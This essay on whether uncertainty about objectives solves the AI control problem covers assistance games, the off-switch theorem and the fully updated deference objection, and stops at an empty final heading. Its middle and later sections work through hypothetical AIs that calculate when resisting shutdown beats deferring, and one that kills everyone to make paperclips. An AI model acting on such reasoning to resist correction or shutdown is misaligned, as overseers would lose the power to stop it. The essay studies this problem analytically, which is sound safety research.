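# Whether Uncertainty About Objectives Can Solve the AI Control Problem

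## What the claim says and the model behind it

The AI control problem is the question of how people can keep the power to correct or stop an AI system that is more capable than they are. As early as 1951, Alan Turing told an audience in Manchester that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, describes the task as "retaining power, forever" over entities far more powerful than their builders. With Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, he has proposed building machines that are uncertain about what they should achieve and have to find out from people. They argue that such a machine has a reason to ask, to accept correction and to let people switch it off. Critics doubt that a superhuman agent would still have this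 reason, suspect that the hard part now lies in the machine's model of the human, and question whether a trained neural network would ever acquire such an objective.

An off switch does not solve the control problem, because most objectives give a capable machine a reason to stop people from using the switch. A robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee has a reason to resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, because it cannot fetch the coffee once it is off. This would matter less if people could write down exactly what they want, but they are bad at that. In one textbook example, a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again, over and over. Russell uses the term "standard model" for the usual way of building AI, in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine optimises it. On his account, people lose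 control when the objective is slightly wrong and the machine has a reason to prevent interruption.

In place of the standard model Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, sets out three principles:

1. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as it can.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of evidence about them.

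"Preferences" here covers everything a person might care about, from pizza toppings to the survival of the species. Formally, it is a ranking of whole futures, including gambles between futures. Russell avoids the word "values" because readers take it to mean that he wants to install a moral code of his own choosing. He has in mind a separate predictive model of each person's preferences, which the machine treats as incomplete. The machine should act on people's preferences without adopting them as its own. A household robot that works out that its owner wants coffee in the morning should make her coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself.

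Russell defines behaviour in the third principle broadly, counting choices, commands, requests and permissions, as well as inaction, artefacts and social institutions. An alien walking through empty houses could infer a good deal about human preferences from the vases standing in the middle of tables. The machine does not have to imitate the behaviour it observes. Russell gives the example of an official who takes bribes because his salary will not cover his children's university fees. A machine that watches him should learn that he badly wants his children educated, and look for a way to help that harms nobody.

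The second principle has no effect without the third. An agent that can never learn more about its objective can replace its uncertainty with an average over the possible objectives, and it will then behave exactly like a machine with one fixed goal. Uncertainty changes the machine's behavior only if it can still get evidence about what people want while it is running. Most of the later dispute is about how long that evidence keeps coming and how well the machine interprets it.

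### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned these ideas into mathematics. The older technique of inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals by watching her act, on the assumption that she acts as well as she can and ignores the observer. The new model makes the observer a second player. Its original name was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL; most authors now call it an assistance game. The two players are a human, H, and a robot, R, where "robot" stands for any AI system. The game is a tuple

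M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, r}, P₀, γ⟩

with these parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) gives the probability of each next state s′, given the present state and both players' actions.
- Θ is a set of possible preferences. One member of it, θ, describes what this particular human wants. She observes θ and the robot does not.
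- r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, and both players receive the same one.
- P₀(s₀, θ) is a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The game begins with a draw of s₀ and θ from P₀. At each step both players see the current state and act, both receive the same reward, and each sees what the other did. A solution is a strategy for each player that together maximize the expected discounted sum of rewards, E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]. The players' payoffs never conflict, whereas an employer has to deal with a worker's own interests. The only difference between the players is that one of them knows θ.

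The robot closes that gap by Bayesian learning, which has three ingredients. The prior, b(θ), is the probability the robot gives to each possible θ before it sees the human act. The human model, πᴴ(aᴴ | s; θ), is the robot's assumption about how likely a person with preferences θ would be to take each action. The posterior, b⁺(θ), is the belief that results after the robot has observed an action, and Bayes' rule ties the three together:

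b⁺(θ) ∝ b(θ) × πᴴ(aᴴ | s; θ)

In words, the robot reweights each hypothesis about the human in proportion to how well it predicted what she did. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses essentially the same tuple ten years later and gives a common model of the human, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to her, at a rate set by a "rationality" parameter β. At β = 0 her actions are random and the robot learns nothing from them. As β grows, the model approaches a person who never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an optimal robot needs nothing from the past except the present state and its current belief about θ, so an analysis of control can focus on that belief.

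Their toy example shows how this works. The human needs office supplies, and her reward for p paperclips and s staples is θp + (1 − θ)s, so θ near 0 means she cares mostly about staples. She moves first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Its prior on θ is uniform between 0 and 1, with mean ½. Based on the prior alone, it should make 50 of each, which is worth 50 in expectation, while 90 of either kind is worth only 45. Suppose the robot's model of the human is that she makes two staples when θ is below ⅓, one of each when θ is between ⅓ and ⅔, and two paperclips when θ is above ⅔. If the robot sees her make two staples, its posterior is uniform between 0 and ⅓, with mean ⅙. Making 90 staples is now worth 75 in expectation, against 50 for the mixed batch, so the robot makes 90 staples.

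The human also has a reason to adapt to the robot. In lecture slides, Russell (2019) works through the case θ = 0.49, a faint preference for staples. On her own she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.90, while one of each would lead it to make 50 of each, worth 50. The totals are 46.92 and 51.00, so she does better to make one of each, losing 0.02 at first but giving the robot a clearer signal. The same holds for every θ between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55. If she makes one of each, a robot that modelled her as maximizing her immediate reward would conclude that θ is exactly 0.5, while a robot that expected her to teach would conclude only that θ is somewhere near the middle. The same action is different evidence under different human models, so it matters a great deal that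 the robot has the right one.

### The off-switch game

The game that carries the argument about control is far smaller. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues strip the situation down to one decision. The robot is considering an action a that would give the human utility U, which may be negative. The robot does not know U. It has three options:

- carry out a at once, bypassing the human, for a payoff of U;
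- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
- propose a and wait, after which the human either lets it proceed (payoff U) or switches it off (payoff 0).

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, point out that the model is not limited to literal off switches. It fits any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a person who knows how much she would like the result but cannot simply describe her preferences to the agent.

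Russell uses a hotel booking as an illustration in *Human Compatible*, and Neth (2025) sets out the example in full in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice, the person it works for. Rob's belief about the utility she would get from the booking is uniform from −40 to 60.

Booking at once is worth the average of that range, which is 10, and doing nothing is worth 0, so Rob should book if those are his only options. Suppose Rob instead proposes the hotel and lets Alice decide. She approves whenever the booking is worth at least 0 to her, and 60 of the 100 units in the range lie above 0, so the probability of approval is 0.6. The average utility is 30 when she approves and 0 when she refuses. Leaving the decision to her is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18.

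The extra 8 comes entirely from the bookings Alice vetoes. With probability 0.4 she would have disliked the hotel, by 20 on average, and 0.4 × 20 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. Write Δ for the advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative. If the human decides rationally, then

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × Pr(U < 0) }

The first term is what the robot gains by deferring when it would otherwise have switched itself off, and the second is what it gains when it would otherwise have acted. Neither can be negative, so deferring is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This is a value-of-information argument. If asking a relevant question has no downside, the answer cannot make the decision that follows worse in expectation.

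The theorem also holds for a confident robot, though the margin can be very small. Neth moves Rob's range to between −10 and 90, so that Rob is 90% sure Alice would like the hotel. Booking is then worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still does better to ask, by half a unit. Under the theorem's conditions the incentive to defer is always positive, but it shrinks to zero as Rob's doubt does.

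The conditions are demanding. First, Alice must know what the hotel is worth to her and decide accordingly. Her veto is useful to Rob only because it tends to come when the booking would be bad for her. If she tossed a coin instead, deferring would be worth 5, half the 10 Rob expects from booking without asking, so he would do better not to ask. A robot has no reason to allow shutdowns that are unrelated to U. Real people fall somewhere between perfect judgement and coin tosses, and the incentive to defer can disappear when the robot's model of their judgement is poor or wrong.

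Deferring must also involve no loss. The sum of 18 leaves out any loss from waiting, interrupting Alice, or missing out on the room while she decides. A loss of more than 8 would reverse the result in the first version of the example, and a loss of more than 0.5 would reverse it in the confident version. Neth adds that the proposal might itself change what Alice wants, in which case her answer would no longer reflect the preferences Rob set out to learn.

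The prior must also give the true value a fair share of probability. Suppose Rob's range ran from 5 to 60, but the booking's true value to Alice was -30. Because every value Rob considers possible is positive, it is certain that Alice would approve. Booking and deferring then have the same expected value, 32.5, and any drawback to asking, however slight, would lead Rob to book. Rob needs to hear Alice's objection, but its beliefs give it no reason to ask. Making the robot as unsure as possible does not solve the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that the robot produces the most value when its stated uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants. Too little uncertainty makes it hard to correct, and too much makes it useless because it no longer knows which actions are worth proposing.

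The theorem also depends on two further conditions. The robot must be an agent that maximises expected utility and expects to keep updating its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the human's decision must be the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that if there were other sources, a robot might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs from one of them and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists much the same conditions for deference: calibrated uncertainty, human interventions that are sufficiently rational signals, and no better way to get the information. The theorem is simple and nobody disputes the arithmetic, but there is disagreement over whether a powerful AI system would meet its conditions, and for how long.

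### Three readings of "solve"

People who debate whether uncertainty about objectives solves the control problem often have different claims in mind. The claim has a strong, a middle and a weak version.

On the strong reading, a well-built uncertain agent stays controllable at any level of capability. Russell often suggests this. In his lecture slides, he writes that better AI means a worse outcome under the standard model, but that under the new model, "The better the AI, the better the outcome!" *If We Succeed* calls uncertainty crucial to building provably beneficial systems "of arbitrary intelligence". *Human Compatible* sketches the sort of theorem he would eventually like to prove, which should hold however smart the machine's components become. But he writes there that "provably beneficial" is "an aspiration rather than a promise", and a theorem about the real world is only as good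 as its assumptions. The off-switch theorem is much narrower than the one he sketches. It covers a single decision and does not include capability as a variable. Capability can still affect its inputs, because a more capable agent may have less doubt about what people want and may judge a given action better than they can. A defender of the strong reading has to show that Δ stays positive, and large enough to matter, as both of those things change.

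The middle reading is a weaker claim, that uncertainty keeps systems correctable for long enough for people to find and repair their mistakes, including mistakes in the human model. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, leans towards this view in his summary of Russell's book. He thinks a completely correct model of how behaviour relates to preferences sounds extremely hard to get. But because uncertainty makes the agent amenable to shutdown, he finds it plausible that people could fix errors as they come up, though it is not obvious to him that this would be enough. Whether the middle reading is true of a given system depends on how quickly the system's uncertainty runs out compared with how quickly its overseers notice that something is wrong, and on whether the errors they need to catch leave the system open to correction.

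The weak reading concerns only what to aim for. The 2016 paper that introduced assistance games offers them as "a formal definition of the value alignment problem", and a definition can be right even if nobody knows how to compute a solution or train a system that embodies one. On this reading, assistance games replace the goal "build a machine that achieves its objectives" with "build a machine that achieves ours, which it does not fully know". The new goal could guide research for decades before anyone built such a machine. But the definition itself is open to challenge. Russell himself lists some of the difficulties: people's preferences conflict with one another, they change over time, and a machine might shift them to make them easier to satisfy. If people have no settled θ for the machine to discover, the definition is incomplete even as a statement of what is wanted.

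## The case for building AI with uncertain objectives

The case for uncertain objectives starts from how little people can tell a machine about what they want. A fixed objective has to settle in advance what the machine should do in every situation it might meet, and nobody can think through every situation. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Hadfield-Menell argued that a machine can gather facts about the world from many sources but can learn what people value only from people. People have limited time, cannot picture truly unfamiliar situations and often have to think hard to find out what they want. Hadfield-Menell suspects that much of the worry about existential risk comes from a gut feeling about this imbalance. He concludes that how fast a system changes the world should depend on how much it knows about people's goals.

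Gaps in an objective matter more because an optimiser looks for whatever scores highest, which can take it outside the situations its designers had in mind. A state of the world can score high because the objective leaves out what is wrong with it, and a more capable machine searches more widely and finds more such states. Hadfield-Menell's example is Facebook, whose systems can measure how much people engage with the site but not how much they regret doing so. A system that maximises engagement will accept any amount of regret for a small gain in clicks, because its objective doesn't include regret. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk to AI safety researchers, gives the extreme case of a machine that prevents climate change by eliminating its cause, the human race.

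Hadfield-Menell told Filan that fixed objectives worked well for researchers in the laboratory because someone outside the system noticed odd behaviour and changed the objective. Breaking some hardware along the way was acceptable. Outside the laboratory, it takes a long time to discover that something is missing from an objective, and longer to add it. An assistance game includes goal correction in the mathematics, as a process that continues while the system runs.

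### Why an uncertain machine would accept correction

In the off-switch game, a machine that is uncertain about its objective treats a person's attempt to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do harm. Russell thinks this affects the machine's behaviour even before anyone reaches for the switch, because it will try to avoid doing anything that would make people want to switch it off.

Filan worried that a robot that calculates how far to trust each command could get the answer wrong, and that some mistakes cannot be undone. He would prefer a robot that obeys even when it thinks the order is a bad idea. Hadfield-Menell replied that strict obedience is sometimes worse. He gave the example of a self-driving car, which may do worse by waiting for instructions from a passenger who has not been watching the road than by following its own best guess.

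Hadfield-Menell wants plain obedience, at least for a long initial period, wherever designers doubt that they have identified everything that matters. He and Smitha Milli simulated a repeated version of the off-switch game and hid from the robot some of the features that determined what people wanted. The robot became confidently wrong, and when enough features were missing, it could disobey the first order. Giving the robot irrelevant extra features did little harm, because it eventually ruled them out. Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to give the robot a much larger set of hypotheses, with room for features that nobody has named yet. Such a robot needs far more evidence before it grows confident, so it defers for longer but is less useful in the meantime.

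### Caution about what cannot be undone

Russell said in his 2024 talk that machines that solve assistance games will be "minimally invasive", changing only the parts of the world they are sure people want changed. In their work on inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Russell and others found that whether uncertainty alone has this effect depends on how the machine plans. Their robot treats the reward function its designers wrote as evidence of what they wanted, and interprets it in light of the environment they wrote it for.

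In one example, a robot's designers picture a park with dirt paths, grass and pots of gold. They want the robot to reach the gold quickly and keep to the dirt where it can. The robot then goes to work in Hawaii, where there is lava. It would have behaved the same way in the park whatever reward the designers had assigned to lava, so that reward is no evidence of what they want. The robot therefore has good reason to be very unsure about lava but fairly sure about grass.

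Suppose a robot can take a shortcut across lava that saves time worth 2, and it thinks the lava itself is equally likely to be worth −20 or +20. The shortcut is worth 2 on average, against 0 for going round, so a robot that maximises expected utility drives into the lava. If it can ask somebody first, it will take the shortcut only when the answer is favourable, which is worth ½ × 22 = 11 on average. It has to ask before it drives, because the lava would destroy it. When there is nobody to ask, the robot needs another source of caution. Hadfield-Menell used a planner that ranks plans by their worst case, so it compares −18 with 0 and goes round.

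His first attempt at such a planner failed completely. A person's choices reveal only differences between rewards, so adding 100 to every reward in a hypothesis does not change the behaviour it predicts, and the robot's inference leaves these constants at arbitrary values. Suppose the hypothesis in which lava is harmful happens to carry an extra 100. Under that hypothesis the shortcut is now worth 82 and the detour 100, while under the other they are still worth 22 and 0. The worst case is then 22 for the lava and 0 for the detour, so the cautious planner drives into the lava. To fix this, the designer has to pick one outcome to have the same value under every hypothesis, and the robot falls back on that outcome when it is unsure. Hadfield-Menell concluded that people have to specify what a system should do when it does not know what to do, because it cannot work that out for itself.

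When a machine is unsure what people want, one natural fallback is to leave things as they are. Rohin Shah and colleagues defended this in a paper on the preferences implicit in the state of the world, which Shah discussed in 2022 on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL. Their robot, like Russell's alien among the vases, infers from an unbroken vase that somebody has been taking care of it, but it can do so only if it knows that a broken vase is very hard to mend. The podcast's host, Robin Chauhan, objected that the world also contains dirty dishes and hunger. Shah answered that a robot able to see the whole world would notice the trucks and cargo ships carrying food, and infer that people want one another fed. It might also infer from aid budgets that Western countries care only a little about hunger elsewhere. He thought this an accurate reading of their actions, though perhaps not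 what anyone would want the robot to learn. A machine guided by the present state of the world will therefore be careful with it, but will also copy people's neglect.

### Real reward and human approval

Russell expected commercial pressure to push AI toward learning people's preferences, because people would pay well for an assistant that knew when they like to hold meetings. Companies met much of that demand with RLHF, in which raters compare a model's outputs and training moves the model toward the ones they prefer. The reward therefore depends on what the rater thinks of the work. A coding assistant gets the same reward for a sound program as for one with a fault the rater misses, and a higher reward for the faulty program if it looks neater.

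In an assistance game, the assistant's reward for a faulty program is what the program is really worth to the user, whether or not she spots the fault. *AssistanceZero* (2025), a paper on training assistants by solving assistance games, concludes that this removes the incentive to deceive, since the assistant's performance depends on the hidden reward and not on the feedback. The assistant also has a reason to be honest, because it learns what the user wants from her reactions, and fooling her would spoil that evidence. Russell compares this kind of deception to a child tidying his room by pushing everything under the bed. He says a solver of assistance games will not do this even when the human can see only part of the situation, though he adds that partial observability brings other failure modes.

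The argument is sound for an agent whose payoff is the hidden reward, but designers would have to give the agent that payoff. They can do this in simulation, where they choose the simulated person's preferences and can score the assistant against them, but they can't directly measure how well an assistant satisfies a real user's preferences. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026), a Berkeley paper co-authored by Russell, the assistant observes the true reward after each round of play. In practice, that reward would have to be estimated from what the user says or does, and an assistant that learned from this signal could again gain by influencing it. The approach therefore has a clear advantage over RLHF in the goal it sets, but it is much less clear that it offers a better way to train an assistant.

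Russell has a separate objection to large language models, which are first trained to imitate people. People have goals, so he thinks the simplest system that imitates them well will probably contain something like those goals and pursue them for itself. His evidence is that chatbots have tried to persuade users to marry them. This is weak evidence of a lasting goal, since the chatbot may only have been continuing a familiar kind of dialogue. But his argument requires only that training by imitation gives no assurance against such goals, whether or not today's models have them.

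### Learning and acting in one process

RLHF usually learns what raters prefer, then trains a model to act on it. In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), Shah and colleagues asked what a system loses by separating these steps. Shah told Chauhan that the assistance model was not new. It goes back to a 2014 paper by Fern and colleagues and to the 2016 work at Berkeley, and his aim was to explain why he liked it.

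He contrasts reward learning with assistance. In reward learning, one module estimates what the human wants, perhaps as a probability distribution, and another module acts on that estimate. In assistance, a single process does both, and the robot learns about θ because learning will help it act.

Shah's main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, where the robot cannot reach her, and it does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. If it thinks all three are equally likely, a guess will be right one time in three. But the crust is the same for every pie, so an assistive robot makes the crust now, waits for Alice to come home, asks her about the filling and finishes the pie. A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can only guess now or leave everything until she gets back.

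Learning and planning in a single process also helps the robot choose which questions to ask. A household robot that only aimed to learn θ would ask when its owner likes to eat dinner, what colour she would paint the house, and where she would hide if aliens landed from Mars, since all of these bear on her preferences. A robot that plans while it learns can recognise that the question about aliens is unlikely to matter and will ask it only if a landing looks imminent.

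An AI with uncertain objectives can also learn and help within the same task. Shah describes a robot that, while loading the dishwasher, notices its owner collecting ingredients for a pie and fetches the mixing bowl and egg beater. A reward learner, by contrast, could watch her bake one day and help the next time.

Shah and his colleagues prove that reward learning is a special case of assistance in which all the communication happens before any of the action. This matters for control because a reward learner can learn nothing further once it starts acting. Like the agent in the previous section, it then behaves as if it had one fixed goal, which is to maximise the average reward across its remaining hypotheses. The assistive robot, however, still plans to use Alice's answer, so it has a reason to keep her able to give one.

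The robot asks only when it expects the answer to change what it does, so it will not ask about situations it fails to foresee. Hadfield-Menell points out that people spend time and mental effort working out what they want, so even an ideal assistant would stop short of learning everything about them. A well-designed system would keep some uncertainty, but only where it had judged that resolving it was not worth the effort. Shah acknowledges that the 2020 paper describes agents that are optimal for a mathematical problem and examines whether their behaviour is what people want, leaving aside how to build them.

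### What the proponents claim today

Hadfield-Menell defends the weak reading of "solve". He told Filan that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool, and that using current technology to design a system as the solution to one would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk. He argued that available methods of Bayesian inference cannot track uncertainty about objectives in a system powerful enough to be dangerous. He thinks the theory can currently guide research, above all into estimating uncertainty about what people value. He also thinks it is probably a mistake to build systems that tend toward fully rational behaviour in the limit, although he was the lead author of theorems about fully rational agents. He expects managing goals to become as important a part of AI as achieving them.

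Russell comes closest to the strong reading. In a 2024 talk, he asked for a mathematically defined problem that would leave people happy with the result however well a machine solved it, and proposed assistance games as the candidate. He thinks this guarantee is provable "under certain assumptions". But he said researchers are not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT, and still have to deal with the irrationality of real people and with a world of many humans and many machines. He also recommended measures that do not depend on assistance games. One is the formal oracle, a system that only chooses the next valid step in a proof. Another is legal "red lines", such as self-replication without permission, which developers would have to show their systems will not cross.

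His position has changed little since then, though he has added more conditions. AAAI's *2025 AI to Benefit Humanity Award Winner* (2025), the award citation from the main American association of AI researchers, names removing the fixed objective as his solution. His own abstract for a February 2025 lecture, on the University of Oxford's *Institute for Ethics in AI Colloquium* page, is more guarded. It says that assistance games are an approach that "seems promising" and leaves open questions for moral philosophers and regulators. Cheng, in *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, explains the lecture's "provably beneficial" AI as systems whose actions people can bound and control using mathematical guarantees. That definition is broader than a machine that learns what people want, and would also include a formal oracle.

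In February 2026 he warned in New Delhi that an unregulated race between companies could end in human extinction (Fortune, 2026). That July he co-wrote a paper with Ananthakrishnan and others. Their model allows a person's preferences to change from round to round, which the 2016 model does not. They repeat the claim that an optimal assistant would avoid misalignment with human values, where "optimal" is subject to the same conditions as in 2016.

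Russell has made a more modest defence in conversation, according to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who worked on early versions of RLHF. Christiano says Russell accepted that inferring people's goals from their behaviour may be hard "in the limit", but hoped that cognitive science could keep up with AI, so that at each stage the best current model of human values would be good enough for people to be happy with machines that act on it. Christiano finds this mostly plausible if the approach only has to work for a short period, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science.

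This is a version of the middle reading. The off-switch argument relies on the machine's doubts to protect people from its mistakes, whereas the hope about cognitive science is that the mistakes will be small enough to tolerate even if the machine stops deferring. Success would then depend on whether cognitive science keeps pace with AI, rather than on theorems. Automation could speed up the study of human judgement, but researchers would have to trust AI systems on the subject where they fear the systems are wrong.

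## The argument that deference ends once the AI has learned enough

The robot in the off-switch game can act, wait for permission or switch itself off. It cannot stay on, study the human until it knows what she wants, and then act without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conceded in 2016 that adding this option might undo their result. Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, reports that this is the objection the alignment researchers he knows cite most often when they reject uncertainty about objectives, though he thinks it is weak.

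The standard statement of the objection is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from about 2017 on Arbital, an online encyclopaedia that covered AI alignment. An agent is "fully updated" when it has taken in all the evidence about its objective that it can reasonably get. The article argues that such an agent has no reason to keep deferring to people, and that an agent that expects to reach this point may have no reason to defer now.

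### Three candidates and an off switch

Suppose an AI thinks that one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ or U₃, is right, and gives each a probability of one third. The three differ so much that no single outcome comes close to the best under all of them. The AI also believes that what people do depends on which function is right, and that people left to themselves will bring about something fairly good by that function's standard. This can hold even if people are much less capable than the AI and what they pursue only resembles the right function.

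The AI comes to favour U₁ and starts work on it. Then it sees its programmers heading for the off switch. On its model of people, they would not do this if U₁ were right, so it drops U₁ and is left with U₂ and U₃ at 50% each. It can now carry on with U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, pursue the best plan for an even mixture of the two, or shut down and leave matters to people. Shutting down beats the mixture whenever

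½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(h₂) + ½U₃(h₃)

Here m is the outcome of the AI's best plan for the mixture, and h₂ and h₃ are the outcomes people would reach on their own if U₂ or U₃ were right. The AI has to choose one plan without knowing which function is right, while people will pursue something close to the right one. This can make up for people being much less capable than the AI.

In an invented example, the AI could achieve a value of 100 if it knew whether U₂ or U₃ was the right function. A compromise between them is worth 40 whichever is right. Fully optimizing one of them is equally likely to yield 100 or 0, so it is worth 50 on average. Shutting down and leaving humans in control is worth 60, so the AI shuts down, although 60 is far less than it could achieve if it knew the right function.

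The result depends on the candidate functions being hard to combine. If U₂ were about paperclips and U₃ about staples, an AI that filled half the universe with each would probably do better on average than any plausible human plan. The result also depends on how productive the AI is relative to people. If the AI became ten times as productive and people did not, its compromise would be worth 400 and the human plan 60, and it would refuse to shut down even at this stage. Defenders can answer that a realistic prior contains a vast number of dissimilar functions, so a single compromise would do badly on most of them.

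### The option of learning first

So far the AI has had to choose using the evidence it already has. The Arbital article adds another option, in which the AI avoids being shut down, gathers as much evidence as possible about which function is right, and only then optimises. Suppose that the AI expects to identify the right function 90% of the time, and that its work is worth nothing when it picks the wrong one.

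| Option | If U₂ is right | If U₃ is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to U₂ | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to U₃ | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Compromise | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Shut down | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Resist, learn, then optimise | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The expected value of resisting is 30 higher than that of shutdown. The two are equal at a reliability of 60%, since 0.6 × 100 = 60. The AI starts at 50%, so it only needs to expect a modest improvement, to just above 60%, for resisting to be the better choice. That is far short of complete knowledge.

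The AI resists shutdown before it has learned anything more, because the value of staying on includes what it will do after learning, and a shutdown now would forfeit that. According to the Arbital article, if outsiders can foresee that the AI will end up wanting to run things without interference, a sufficiently capable AI can foresee it too, and will act accordingly from the start. This is consistent with the Bayesian rule that an agent cannot predict the direction in which its own beliefs will move. The AI only has to predict that it will know more later and that acting on more knowledge is worth more, not whether it will settle on U₂ or U₃.

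Rob asked Alice about the hotel for the same reason, because information improves decisions. But if Alice vetoes the hotel, Rob loses only one booking and can still help her tomorrow, while an AI that the programmers switch off loses every later chance to use what it would have learned. *The Veto Variable* calls deference "hostage to the information architecture", and in this example the AI can get the information without accepting shutdown.

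Resistance may also fail. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, resistance would be worth trying only if it succeeded more than two thirds of the time, since ⅔ × 90 = 60. A weak system would therefore give in. But its programmers could infer little from this about what it would do later, because its behaviour would depend on how strong it was.

Designers would struggle to keep the AI deferring by making it believe that it can't learn which function is right. Human control is worth 60 under both functions, while no single plan of the AI's is worth more than 50 on average. So people must do different things depending on which function is right, and the AI can find out by watching them. If they did the same thing in both cases and it was worth 60, the AI could do that thing itself, probably better, and would have no reason to shut down. If the AI's uncertainty has no connection with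 human behaviour, handing control to people doesn't help it, and it ends up pursuing the average of the candidate functions as a fixed goal.

### When the right answer is not on the list

So far, an AI that resists has benefited people, at least on average. Now suppose people want something that none of the three functions describes. The programmers try to switch the AI off because U₁ is bad for them. The AI correctly rules out U₁ but wrongly concludes that U₂ or U₃ must be right. It learns what it can, settles on U₂ and brings about an outcome that scores 100 by U₂ but is worth −100 to people.

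At the moment of decision, the AI still calculates that resisting is worth 90 and shutdown 60, because it gives no probability to the possibility in which resisting is worth −100. People end up 160 worse off than if they had kept control. They can't protest effectively either, because the AI can treat a protest only as evidence for U₂ over U₃ or the reverse.

Scott Alexander illustrates the problem in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Its makers point out that it doesn't know the colour, and that if it lets them switch it off, they will fill the universe with things they like, many of them in the right colour. So the AI asks them their favourite colour, they answer red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

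The Arbital article uses V for the objective that people really intend and T for the one the AI will reach after all its learning. If T is close to V, the off switch hardly matters, because people could let the AI run. If T is far from V, the AI has the same reasons to resist shutdown as a machine whose goal was always T, and the same reasons to resist changes to its prior. Its uncertainty protects people only until it works out where its learning will lead. The article judged in 2017 that every prior anyone knew how to write down would probably lead to a T far from V.

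A designer might therefore have the AI assign some probability to the right function being missing from its list. Suppose the AI expects resisting to be worth 90 if the function is on the list and −100 if it is missing, and human control to be worth 60 either way. It will accept shutdown only if it thinks there is at least a 16% chance that the function is missing, because 90 − 190 × 0.16 is about 60. To reach 16% from a starting point of 0.1%, it would have to see behavior, such as people running for the switch, that is about 190 times more likely with the function missing than with it present. Panic might well be that informative. But the designer would have to specify how people behave when they want something the AI has never considered, and the AI would have to keep expecting its own reasoning to fail even after taking their panic into account.

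The Arbital article identifies this second requirement as the main obstacle. An agent normally revises its beliefs and then trusts the revised ones. But when people try to stop it, they want it to infer that acting on whatever it works out about its objective will be worse than what they would do, even after it has taken that inference into account. The article's closest parallel is Death in Damascus, a puzzle in decision theory in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that whichever of two cities he chooses will turn out to be the wrong one. It is unclear whether any theory of how to reason in that situation would lead to a usable off switch.

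### Asking permission to go on learning

In the same post, Alexander published an exchange in which Russell answered the argument in discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied, among other things, that "keep observing" is itself an action, so the off-switch theorem applies to it. An AI that wants to go on learning should say so and let people refuse, unless it is certain what they will decide. People have no reason to object if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, but otherwise, such as when the AI is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, it has a reason to ask.

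On the numbers above, Russell is right if the human is ideally informed. Suppose the AI stops work on U₁ and asks to stay on, and people refuse in exactly the 10% of cases where its learning would go wrong. Asking is then worth 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 60 = 96, compared with 90 for resisting.

But people would have to judge whether a machine more capable than they are will draw the right conclusions about them, which is harder than deciding whether they like a hotel. If they wrongly refused in more than one in six of the cases where learning would have succeeded, the value of asking would fall below 90. An AI that was 99% reliable would stop asking if they wrongly refused in more than about 1.5% of those cases. So the better the AI thinks it is at learning what people want, the more reliable they must be for it to accept their refusal.

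Yudkowsky answers that the AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubt, which can happen well before it is certain. Because the AI can predict this, he argues, it will defend itself in the meantime. Russell's reply holds as long as the AI treats a refusal as good evidence about its whole plan, including the learning, but the AI Yudkowsky describes treats it as evidence only about which candidate objective is right and expects to get that evidence in other ways.

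### Whether the prior is to blame

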